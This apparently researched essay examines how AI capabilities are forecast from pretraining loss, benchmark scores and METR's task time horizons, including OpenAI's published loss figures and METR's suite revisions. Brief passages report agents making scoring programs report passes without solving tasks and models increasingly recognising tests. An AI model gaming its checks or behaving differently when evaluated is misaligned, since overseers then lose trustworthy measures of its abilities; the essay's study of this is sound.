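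In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identify a further source of noise in multiple-choice tests. A model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability, so its score also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. If a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 2% to 4% but raises that of a wrong answer from 1% to 5%, its loss on the right answer improves, but it now gets the question wrong.

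The study measured the effect on five families of models and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers divided the right answer's probability by the total probability of the available options, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for only 40% of the questions. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relation further.

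Whole tests can misbehave too. A common formula for converting loss into a score is

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

where *x* is the loss on held-out text, *y* is the score, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted for each test. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tests from an earlier study by Gadre and others and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, or went down as the loss improved. The pattern also depended on details of the set-up. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study and followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices.

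Gadre and others found clearer trends after averaging over dozens of tests. Many of the irregularities are specific to one test, so they partly cancel out in an average, which is why capability indices pool many benchmarks. Averaging also makes the forecast less specific, since a hospital can't tell from a good prediction of the average whether a model will pass the one test it cares about.

A more detailed prediction method can recover some precision. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) groups questions by how their difficulty changes with scale, predicts scores for the groups that change predictably, and uses those to estimate the score for the whole test. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the average error across eight benchmarks was 1.55%.

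### Different data, same loss

Recent tests of the relation between loss and benchmark scores agree best when the training text stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and others that models with equal loss have equal abilities across changes in size, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as they learn from the same data. Two of the 2026 paper's authors were among the previous year's sceptics. Their earlier objection still applies, because knowing that models with the same loss get the same score isn't enough to predict the score of a model with a lower loss than any yet trained.

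*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) likewise reports that models of several sizes, trained with several ways of stretching a limited supply of text, fall on one curve. The evidence is weaker for hard maths and coding problems. Small models score close to chance on these, so the curve relates loss on general text to loss on the correct answers, which doesn't directly show whether a model can solve the problem.

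Developers, however, change their training data from one generation to the next. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models reached good scores sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did when it was measured on computer code. So if a forecaster fits a curve to one generation of models and applies it to the next, the error may depend on an arbitrary choice of held-out text.

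Loss can also fail to predict benchmark scores when the data stay fixed. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), ordinary language models kept improving on benchmarks after they had overfitted and their loss on held-out text was rising. The gap between their loss on right and wrong answers was still widening, and that gap determines which answer a model picks on a multiple-choice question. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) found that loss didn't predict how well models handle long documents. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a training setting that keeps a network's weights small, and found that in some model families a lower pretraining loss went with worse reasoning after further training.

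### Scores after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning raises scores without lowering pretraining loss, so it might break the relation between the two. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* using chess, where it was practical to vary both stages of training. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, taught them to write out possible lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if every move in its solution was correct.

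Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the results fitted the formula

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C_{RL}}{C_{ref}}$$

*R* is the share of puzzles that the model solves in one attempt, *L* is its pretraining loss, and *C*<sub>RL</sub> is the compute used for reinforcement learning. *C*<sub>ref</sub> is a fixed reference amount of that compute. The function *f* gives the score at the reference amount, and *g* gives the gain from each tenfold increase in *C*<sub>RL</sub>. This gain depends on the number of parameters *N* and, more strongly, on the number of pretraining tokens *T*.

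Pretraining loss predicted the final scores well. The absolute rank correlation was 0.93 with the reference set at 10^16 operations and 0.99 at 10^20, so the prediction improved with more reinforcement learning. A billion-parameter language model showed a similar pattern on maths problems.

*EvoLM* (2025) reports a correlation near zero between loss and accuracy on reasoning tasks. Its result differs from that of Shen and colleagues because it measures loss after the later stages of training, whereas they measured it before those stages. Forecasters who use loss as a bridge variable should therefore take it from the base model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) offers another predictor, the chance that a base model gets a problem right at least once in several attempts, which rose together with the model's result after reinforcement learning.

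To use the chess formula, forecasters must project the compute used for reinforcement learning as well as the pretraining loss. The formula also comes from small experiments, whose largest pretraining runs used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute in the largest runs of 2023. Shen and colleagues fitted it only to puzzles of medium difficulty, because the estimated gains from reinforcement learning shrank when strong models came close to solving all the easy puzzles.

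### Scores as a second bridge

Many of the tests in the older papers have reached the same ceiling. Specially trained models were already near human level on SuperGLUE, one of Finnveden's benchmark suites, when he wrote his post. MMLU was close to its ceiling in the year Du and colleagues published their threshold for it. On a sigmoid, an improvement in loss that raises a score from 50% to 73% raises a 95% score only to 98%, so a saturated test barely separates a good model from a much better one.

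On harder tests, the small models that researchers can afford to train in large numbers score at chance. A test hard enough for the date being forecast may therefore provide only a handful of usable data points, while one easy enough to fit a curve on small models may saturate before that date.

Benchmark scores still give forecasters a second way to compare a projected loss with human performance. They also keep the forecast linked to compute, unlike a line fitted to release dates.

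The forecast of the compute needed to reach a target score is another source of error, and a flat scaling law magnifies it. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, going from 10 to 100 times Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss by only 0.035. If the fitted curve misplaces the loss at which models reach the target score by that much, the compute forecast is off by a factor of ten.

Benchmark scores also don't show how much real-world impact a model will have. People who write the reference answers for language tests often disagree about ambiguous questions, so a model can match human performance by picking one of the plausible answers. A company that wants to automate its customer service needs to know how often the model will make mistakes that matter, which these test scores don't measure.

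## OpenAI's published pretraining loss, 2022 to 2026

Forecasters who used pretraining loss long had to estimate it for the best models because AI companies kept the figures secret. Liu, for example, put an estimate of GPT-4's training compute into the Chinchilla formula. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, in the essay in which Jakub Pachocki proposes loss as a shared measure of progress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the "most important thing" the company had published in a while, according to the Hindustan Times.

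OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out snapshot of its own code. Pachocki chose this text because OpenAI relies on it most to judge pretraining. He considers code a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on.

The essay gives only a few values. The table also converts the loss to bits and to the typical probability of the true token. A model that gives a token probability *p* can store it in −log₂ *p* bits, so a better predictor is also a better compressor, and Pachocki describes a pretrained model as a compressor.

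| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the true token | Bits per token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 1.43 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 1.31 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | above 0.45 | below 1.15 | "Transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An unnamed model | 0.76 | 0.47 | 1.10 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
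| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.98–1.01 | Unknown |

The fourth row is based on OpenAI's experience. Its staff had been giving their models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began when they switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

### Pachocki's case for loss

Pachocki divides AI development into two steps. Pretraining creates a model with abilities that are hard to predict, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then draw those abilities out. He thinks a measure of the first step will outlast any measure of the second, because developers have to keep replacing their capability tests. Giving GPT-2 a modern benchmark would make little sense, and GPT-4 had largely saturated the ones researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Loss on held-out text has been OpenAI's main measure of pretraining throughout.

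He also worries about what happens when AI systems start to improve pretraining themselves. The sudden run of mathematical results suggests to him that deep learning research could change just as abruptly. Deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but its researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. He thinks a similar run of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. Measuring loss would capture such advances, whether people or machines found them, but measuring training compute would miss them because they would let a developer build a better model with the same number of operations.

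For these reasons Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current methods of checking models to work less well in the 0.68–0.70 window, partly because the models will recognise tests more often.

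The essay lists two weaknesses of loss besides its missing link to useful tasks and its omission of gains made after pretraining. Developers use different test texts and training mixtures, so their losses are hard to compare, and nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach on OpenAI's code.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing its loss curve. He charts it separately from OpenAI's, and loss falls over time in both charts. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks a limit based on loss has drawbacks that a complete scheme would have to make up for.

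### METR's two-segment fit

METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, published an analysis of the figures two days after Raschka and other commentators began discussing them. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Biological Anchors, was one of the contributors.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plot loss against release date and fit a line with one bend, in February 2026. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year before the bend and about 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. They leave an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

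The first segment of the fitted line, from 2022 to the bend, drops by 0.07 to 0.09, depending on where in 2022 it starts. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone, so almost all the improvement in this segment came at its beginning. The loss of later models stayed close to GPT-4's until early 2026.

GPT-4.5 doesn't fit this account. It was a much larger model that OpenAI released in early 2025, and it had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out in 2026. OpenAI could therefore reach a lower loss a year before the bend, but it went on releasing models that predicted its code less well. A forecaster who tracked the lowest loss to date would see an earlier drop and a gentler bend.

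The second slope comes from a handful of models released within about nine months. A line with one bend has four adjustable numbers (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the bend), and OpenAI published only 13 points. The loss has fallen enough since February that some acceleration is hard to deny, but the rate of 0.156 could easily change with the next two or three models.

Release dates can distort the slopes as well. Suppose a company finishes pretraining two models a year apart, but releases the first after nine months and the second after three. The releases are six months apart, so the loss appears to fall twice as fast as it actually did.

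### Why the fall became steeper

Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automation. He adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

*gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar explanation, which gw calls the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it completed a pretraining run internally named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. With its pretraining problems solved, the company could apply the accumulated research and then do one or more larger runs with computing power it had been unable to use. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra,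 which left time for another run, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this account, but faults METR's report for leaving it out.

The two explanations imply different forecasts, although both would produce the same bend in a chart of loss against time. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the steep fall should end when the backlog does, and the loss should go back to falling at whatever rate new research and data centres support. If AI systems were speeding up the research, each better model would help to build the next, and the steep rate could last or increase.

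Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training operations on the horizontal axis, which would help to separate the effect of more compute from that of better algorithms or data. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, the gains came from compute alone. If they lie below it, algorithms or data improved, though the chart still wouldn't show whether people or machines had made the improvements. Raschka takes the figures as confirmation that pretraining never stopped delivering gains and had only become less exciting to talk about than reinforcement learning.

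### The flat years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2

The flat stretch is a serious problem for using loss as a bridge variable. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4, yet its base model predicted OpenAI's code only slightly better than GPT-4's did. Commentators concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training and from the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

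Other measures rose quickly over the same period. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on most of its measures around the time reasoning models arrived. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, traces that acceleration largely to OpenAI's models.

Someone who knew GPT-4's loss in 2023 and exactly predicted the loss of OpenAI's models through 2025 would still have missed most of the change in their abilities. Ranking the models by loss also puts them in the wrong order of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-5.2, which came later and benefited from reasoning methods.

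Pachocki's division into two steps offers a partial defence. He writes that GPT-4 could already reason productively in steps, which led OpenAI to develop the ability deliberately and produce the modern reasoning models. On this view, the ability was present at a loss of 0.91 but took further work to bring out. Chess experiments by Shen and colleagues support a version of this, since pretraining loss predicted final scores well once they accounted for the compute spent on reinforcement learning. But forecasters then need a second projection for the later stages of training, which OpenAI's loss series doesn't cover.

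The defence also makes latent ability hard to test. If a model shows a new skill two years after pretraining, Pachocki can credit the pretraining and a sceptic can credit the work done since. A developer could settle the question by applying the same later training to base models with different losses, as Shen and colleagues did with small chess models. OpenAI has published no such comparison for its products.

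### Tokenizers

Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose one tokenizer splits a file into 400 tokens, and a model predicts it with a loss of 0.90 nats per token, or 360 nats in total. If a second tokenizer splits the same file into 360 longer tokens, and a model using it assigns the same probability to the whole file, the total is still 360 nats but the loss is 1.00, even though both models predict the file equally well.

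*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* compared 19 models from five families on Wikipedia articles and found that tokenizer differences can change perplexity by up to 21.6%. That is about 0.2 in log-perplexity, nearly as much as the fall from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76. The effect may be smaller on code, and it should matter less within one company's series than between companies.

GPT-4o, released in 2024, uses a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary than the one used by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and some readers worry that OpenAI's published figures don't correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. Without a correction, the models after GPT-4 would look worse than they were, and part of the flat stretch would come from the change in tokenizer. That would make the bend look sharper, but it couldn't explain why the loss began to fall quickly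 in 2026, two years after the change.

Dividing by the length of the text in bytes solves the problem of units:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L \times \text{number of tokens}}{\ln 2 \times \text{number of bytes}}$$

Both models in the example score 0.43 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggested that companies may need to report bits per byte when they compare models with different tokenizers.

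Microsoft did not need it for its own comparison, because its model uses OpenAI's tokenizer. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft measured its base model MAI-2 on OpenAI's code and got a log-perplexity of 0.819, which Suleyman places in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. This compares the two companies' models directly on the same text. If the two base models have nearly the same loss, a forecaster who relies on loss should expect them to have similar abilities after similar further training. A large difference in abilities would count against the method.

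Few other companies could repeat what Microsoft did, because OpenAI controls the text. If companies used a shared public text instead, developers could train on it, which would make their models' loss on it misleadingly low.

### The choice of text and a possible artefact

The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series about AI and computing power, is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. At least one other commentator thinks this is unlikely but possible, and OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out set is small.

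A small set adds random error, but probably too little to create the bend. The loss has fallen by roughly 0.1 since February. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of about 2 nats, which is a rough assumption, the average has a standard error of 0.02 over 10,000 independent tokens and 0.002 over a million. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, which makes the error larger. But every model is tested on the same text, so a passage that is unusually hard for one is likely to be hard for the others, and much of the error cancels when they are compared.

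A systematic error is more plausible. A company can get better at predicting text like OpenAI's codebase by training on more code, and Raschka lists the choice of how much code to include among the unglamorous ways pretraining improves. If OpenAI raised the share of code in early 2026, the loss on its codebase would fall faster than the loss on English prose, and the curve would overstate the general improvement. Pachocki recognises the reverse problem when he exempts GPT-2 and GPT-3 from the test. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that the choice of held-out text could change which of two groups of models appeared to be ahead at equal loss.

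OpenAI could resolve much of this doubt by publishing the same models' losses on several kinds of text. If the loss trend bent in early 2026 on all of them, a change in the training mixture would be an unlikely cause. Pachocki expects developers who commit to transparency to find ways to compare base models across datasets, and the Kempner Institute's results on converting losses between datasets lend this some support.

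### Projecting the loss forward

At METR's steeper rate, loss would fall from the model at 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's window, in a little over five months. At the rate from before February 2026, it would take more than three years. The input link therefore depends almost entirely on whether the recent acceleration lasts.

A scaling law should do better because it predicts loss from the causes of improvement instead of the date, but its weak point is the floor. The table below assumes that loss on OpenAI's code shrinks towards its floor at the rate in the corrected Chinchilla formula, so each tenfold increase in effective compute removes about a third of the excess above it. The last column uses the growth in effective compute estimated earlier from Epoch AI's 2023 settings, about 0.8 orders of magnitude a year. Both assumptions are only illustrative, because Chinchilla's constants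 come from web text.

| Assumed floor | Increase in effective compute, 0.91 to 0.76 | Increase in effective compute, 0.76 to 0.69 | Years for the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5 times | 2.5 times | 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 13 times | 6 times | 1.0 |
| 0.60 | 41 times | 25 times | 1.8 |
| 0.65 | 125 times | 300 times | 3.1 |

The published losses aren't enough to determine which row is right. A floor of 0.30 gives about the same date as METR's steep slope, and a floor of 0.65 gives about the same date as the shallow one.

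At 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, effective compute would have grown about 600-fold between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the autumn of 2026. Every row in the second column implies much less growth. One explanation, from gw, is that OpenAI's pretraining stalled for a couple of years. Another is that loss on code responds more weakly to compute than loss on web text does, in which case all the increases in the table are too small.

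### Abilities known only afterwards

Pachocki can match abilities to losses because he has seen the models. He stresses that nobody could have worked out the matches in advance, and he doesn't claim to know what abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, made the point more sharply, saying that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear where on the chart's vertical axis. The thresholds that Du and colleagues found in much smaller models were also visible only after the models had crossed them.

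Even the known pairs of loss and ability are imprecise. OpenAI trains a limited number of models, so the results in mathematics could have become possible at any loss between that of the model it had been using and 0.76. The new model may also have had better training after pretraining. Almost everything about these systems improves over time, so a drop in loss and a jump in ability can coincide without one causing the other. Raschka finds it fascinating that log-perplexity still tracks the performance users perceive so well, but the years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are a large exception.

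A forecaster also can't assume that equal falls in loss bring equal gains in capability. The fall from 0.76 to the window is 0.06 to 0.08, about the same as the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares prediction accuracy in AI to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but doesn't rise or fall with it in equal steps. Pachocki expects small gains to count for more as a model approaches the floor, but nobody can say how much more without knowing where the floor is.

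Epoch AI designed its Direct Approach to avoid this problem by calculating the loss at which a model could automate research. OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. Pachocki expects models to reach 0.68, so the floor must be lower than that, and the model at 0.76 must have an excess loss of at least 0.08. An ideal judge could tell its text from human writing after 27 tokens or fewer. Epoch AI's median estimate is that a human judge needs 53 times as many tokens, which gives at most about 1,500, or roughly a quarter of a scientific paper. By that standard the model is well short of doing research, yet OpenAI reports that it produced groundbreaking mathematics.

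The comparison is loose, because the judge would be reading OpenAI's code and the mathematical results came from a model with further training. But the mismatch is in the direction Barnett and Besiroglu predicted when they called their compute requirement an upper bound. Forecasters have to learn from actual models the loss at which a model can do valuable research, and so far they can look up the loss for an ability only if models already have it.

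## METR's time horizon: extrapolating the length of tasks

A forecaster who projects a loss of 0.69 still has to find out what a model with that loss can do. METR instead chose a bridge variable that describes the tasks a model can do. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model is expected to complete with a given probability, usually 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model itself may take more or less time than that.

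### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR starts with tasks that a computer can mark automatically. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used 170 of them, drawn from software engineering and research. One of the easiest, picking the shell script from a list of four file names, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One of the hardest, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of about thirty, takes eight hours.

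METR then times skilled people on the tasks. In the 2025 study, they had about five years of relevant experience on average and knew the field but not the particular project. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task is two hours long. If nobody has timed a task, or nobody has finished it, a researcher estimates its length.

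The models work as agents on the same tasks. A program called a scaffold lets the model run commands, read the results and continue. Each agent attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. If a task is scored on a continuous scale, METR sets the pass mark at the level skilled people achieve.

Agents pass short tasks more often than long ones. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from near-certain success to near-certain failure:

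$$p(t) = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the length of the task, *p* is the agent's chance of passing it, and *σ* is the logistic function, 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−x</sup>). The fitting program picks the values of *h* and *β* that make the agent's record of passes and failures most probable. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate:

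$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For 80%, the term in brackets is one quarter. The table shows two imaginary agents that both have a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Length of task | Agent with *β* = 1 | Agent with *β* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% | 84% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 70% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 30% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 16% |
| **80% horizon** | **15 minutes** | **6 minutes** |

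The agent with the flatter curve passes more of the very long tasks and fails more of the short ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a curve about that flat on METR's 2025 suite. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the model's 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon only 27 minutes.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this chart means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. If horizons go from one hour to four hours in 14 months, they double every seven months. Like any line fitted to release dates, this one does not account for a slowdown in a cause of progress, such as the growth in compute.

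### The 2025 trend and a month of work

Kwa and colleagues measured 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. It doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same pace, every 204 days.

Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any single horizon. If the hour-long tasks in the suite happen to be easy, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope stays the same. Even if every horizon were ten times too long, each milestone would arrive only 3.3 doublings later than forecast, which is less than two years at 207 days per doubling.

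To forecast impact from the trend, METR asked when the horizon would reach 167 hours, about one month of full-time work. It chose this threshold for two reasons. Richard Ngo had argued in 2023 that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people who are given a month for a task would necessarily beat humans at writing large applications, founding startups and making new scientific discoveries. A month is also roughly how long new employees take to learn the job and begin to earn their salaries, so an AI with that horizon might be able to pick up a company's context as an employee does.

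Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for a one-month horizon was mid-2029. The paper's introduction gives a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031, but its discussion ends the range in mid-2030. The trend from 2024 onwards was faster and pointed to 2027 or even late 2026, but it included only seven leading models, and the team had little confidence in it. The ranges reflect measurement noise but leave out possible changes in the trend and doubts about whether the results carry over to real work. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to these two omitted factors.

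No measurement yet supports the arguments for choosing a month. Ngo's definition also requires more than the time horizon measures. The AI must outperform most people on tasks in general, while a one-month horizon requires success half the time on software and research tasks. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge the difference and say only that they can't rule out that such a system would be transformative.

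### A larger suite and a correction

In January 2026 METR replaced the suite with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scoring functions had errors, or agents could pass without doing the work. The new suite has 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more, up from 14. METR also moved its tests to a different software platform, which had only a small effect.

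| Model | Horizon on the old suite (minutes) | Horizon on the new suite (minutes) | 95% interval on the new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

The estimated time horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose, which made the trend steeper. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for models since 2024. For the whole period since 2019 it stayed at 196 days, but METR hadn't retested any model from before 2023, so the early part of that trend still uses the old figures.

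The new doubling times lie within the old confidence intervals, but this is less reassuring than it seems because the intervals describe how much the result might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks. METR concluded that the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty, so the new suite measures a slightly different trend. It considered this a natural result of adding tasks without a strict selection rule.

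METR also found a mistake in its own fitting program. The program penalised steep curves with a term that grew with *β*², which made every curve a little too flat. A strong model passes most of the short tasks, so if its curve declines too gradually, it crosses 50% at too long a task length. METR removed the penalty on 3 March 2026, which shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Weak models' horizons had mostly been too short, so the correction also lengthens the doubling times somewhat.

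The selection of models also adds some noise. METR says on its page for the series, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may skip some releases because it has limited capacity.

### The edge of the suite

The new suite was nearly too easy within weeks. METR estimated a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

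To find the task length at which an agent starts to fail, METR needs tasks that the agent can do and longer ones that it can't. Its suite had no task longer than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 could already do many of the hardest. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a 2026 post by a member of METR's staff, counts 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

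In March 2026 METR tested how much its choices of analysis affect the results. The table gives the effects on recent models.

| Choice or source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the suite contains | Often up to a factor of two either way | Wide intervals too |
| A different curve in place of the logistic | Up to 35% shorter | Up to 100% longer |
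| Leaving out the publicly available tasks | 40% shorter for Opus 4.6, little change for most others | Mostly shorter |
| Capping human times at eight hours | 10–15% shorter | Little change |
| Correcting for noise in human times | Perhaps 30% shorter (0–60%) | Perhaps 20% longer (0–50%) |

The choice of curve can make a model's 50% time horizon fall when its results improve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve makes such failures almost impossible, so the fitted curve was flatter. METR then changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the fitted curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

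The effect of the public tasks came almost entirely from four machine-learning engineering tasks of eight hours each. Opus 4.5 had passed them 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 passed three of them every time and the other in 86% of attempts. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of them, and METR thinks the scores are genuine and the model is just very good at optimisation problems. A few tasks can move a horizon by almost five hours, so the precise figure means little.

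The task times are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January suite and estimated the rest. It calculates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. With errors that large, the tasks listed as longest probably rank there partly because their lengths were overestimated, which lengthens the measured horizons of the strongest models.

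Timing three people on each of twenty one-month tasks would take about 10,000 hours of skilled work, four times as much as METR used for the whole 2025 study. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) nonetheless says that METR must build much longer tasks, because the tasks in the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less.

Cheating is also a problem at this level. An agent may make the scoring program report a pass without solving the task, and METR can count that attempt as a pass or a failure. The choice matters a good deal because there are so few long tasks, and METR's June 2026 result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on it.

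These errors affect forecast dates less than they affect estimates for individual models. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a difference of 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months at one doubling every 131 days. Later models exceeded the suite's range by more. The newsletter article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports a horizon of roughly 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and METR's caution that measurements at that level are noisy.

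### Longer tasks and a test of the forecasts

METR published its next revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It presents evidence from tests that bear on how much AI could speed up AI research. The revised suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

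In its 2025 paper, METR found that the time horizon doubled every seven months. Press coverage of the update incorrectly gives the doubling time in the original chart as four months, which is closer to the rate for models released since 2023.

We can roughly test the earlier trends against the new figure. The table projects o3's horizon, 110 minutes at its release in April 2025, forward at three of METR's doubling times. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and a working week is about 40 hours.

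| Doubling time | Period it describes | Projected horizon, September 2026 | Date of a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to 2025 | 10 hours | December 2028 |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 27 hours | August 2027 |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 94 hours | November 2026 |

Growth was much faster than the long-run trend predicted, but slower than the most recent trend predicted. Part of the recent trend's overshoot arose because METR calculated the 89-day figure before it removed the penalty in March. If Astra's horizon is 40 hours and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the leading model would reach a month of work around April 2027, two years before the original central estimate. But these figures come from different suites, and the estimate for Astra probably has a wide interval too.

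The choice of which years to fit therefore affects the forecast more than all the statistical refinements in METR's sensitivity analysis. In 2025 a forecaster could reasonably have preferred the longer record because it included more models, but that forecast would have been wrong so far. Kwa and colleagues did notice that o3 was further above the long-run trend line than chance would easily explain, and said the trend might have sped up.

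The measurements don't show which kind of speed-up occurred. Progress may have moved from one steady exponential to a faster one around 2024, in which case the new rate could last for years. Or growth may be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before, so the horizon could reach a given length much sooner. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, and the horizon becomes infinite.

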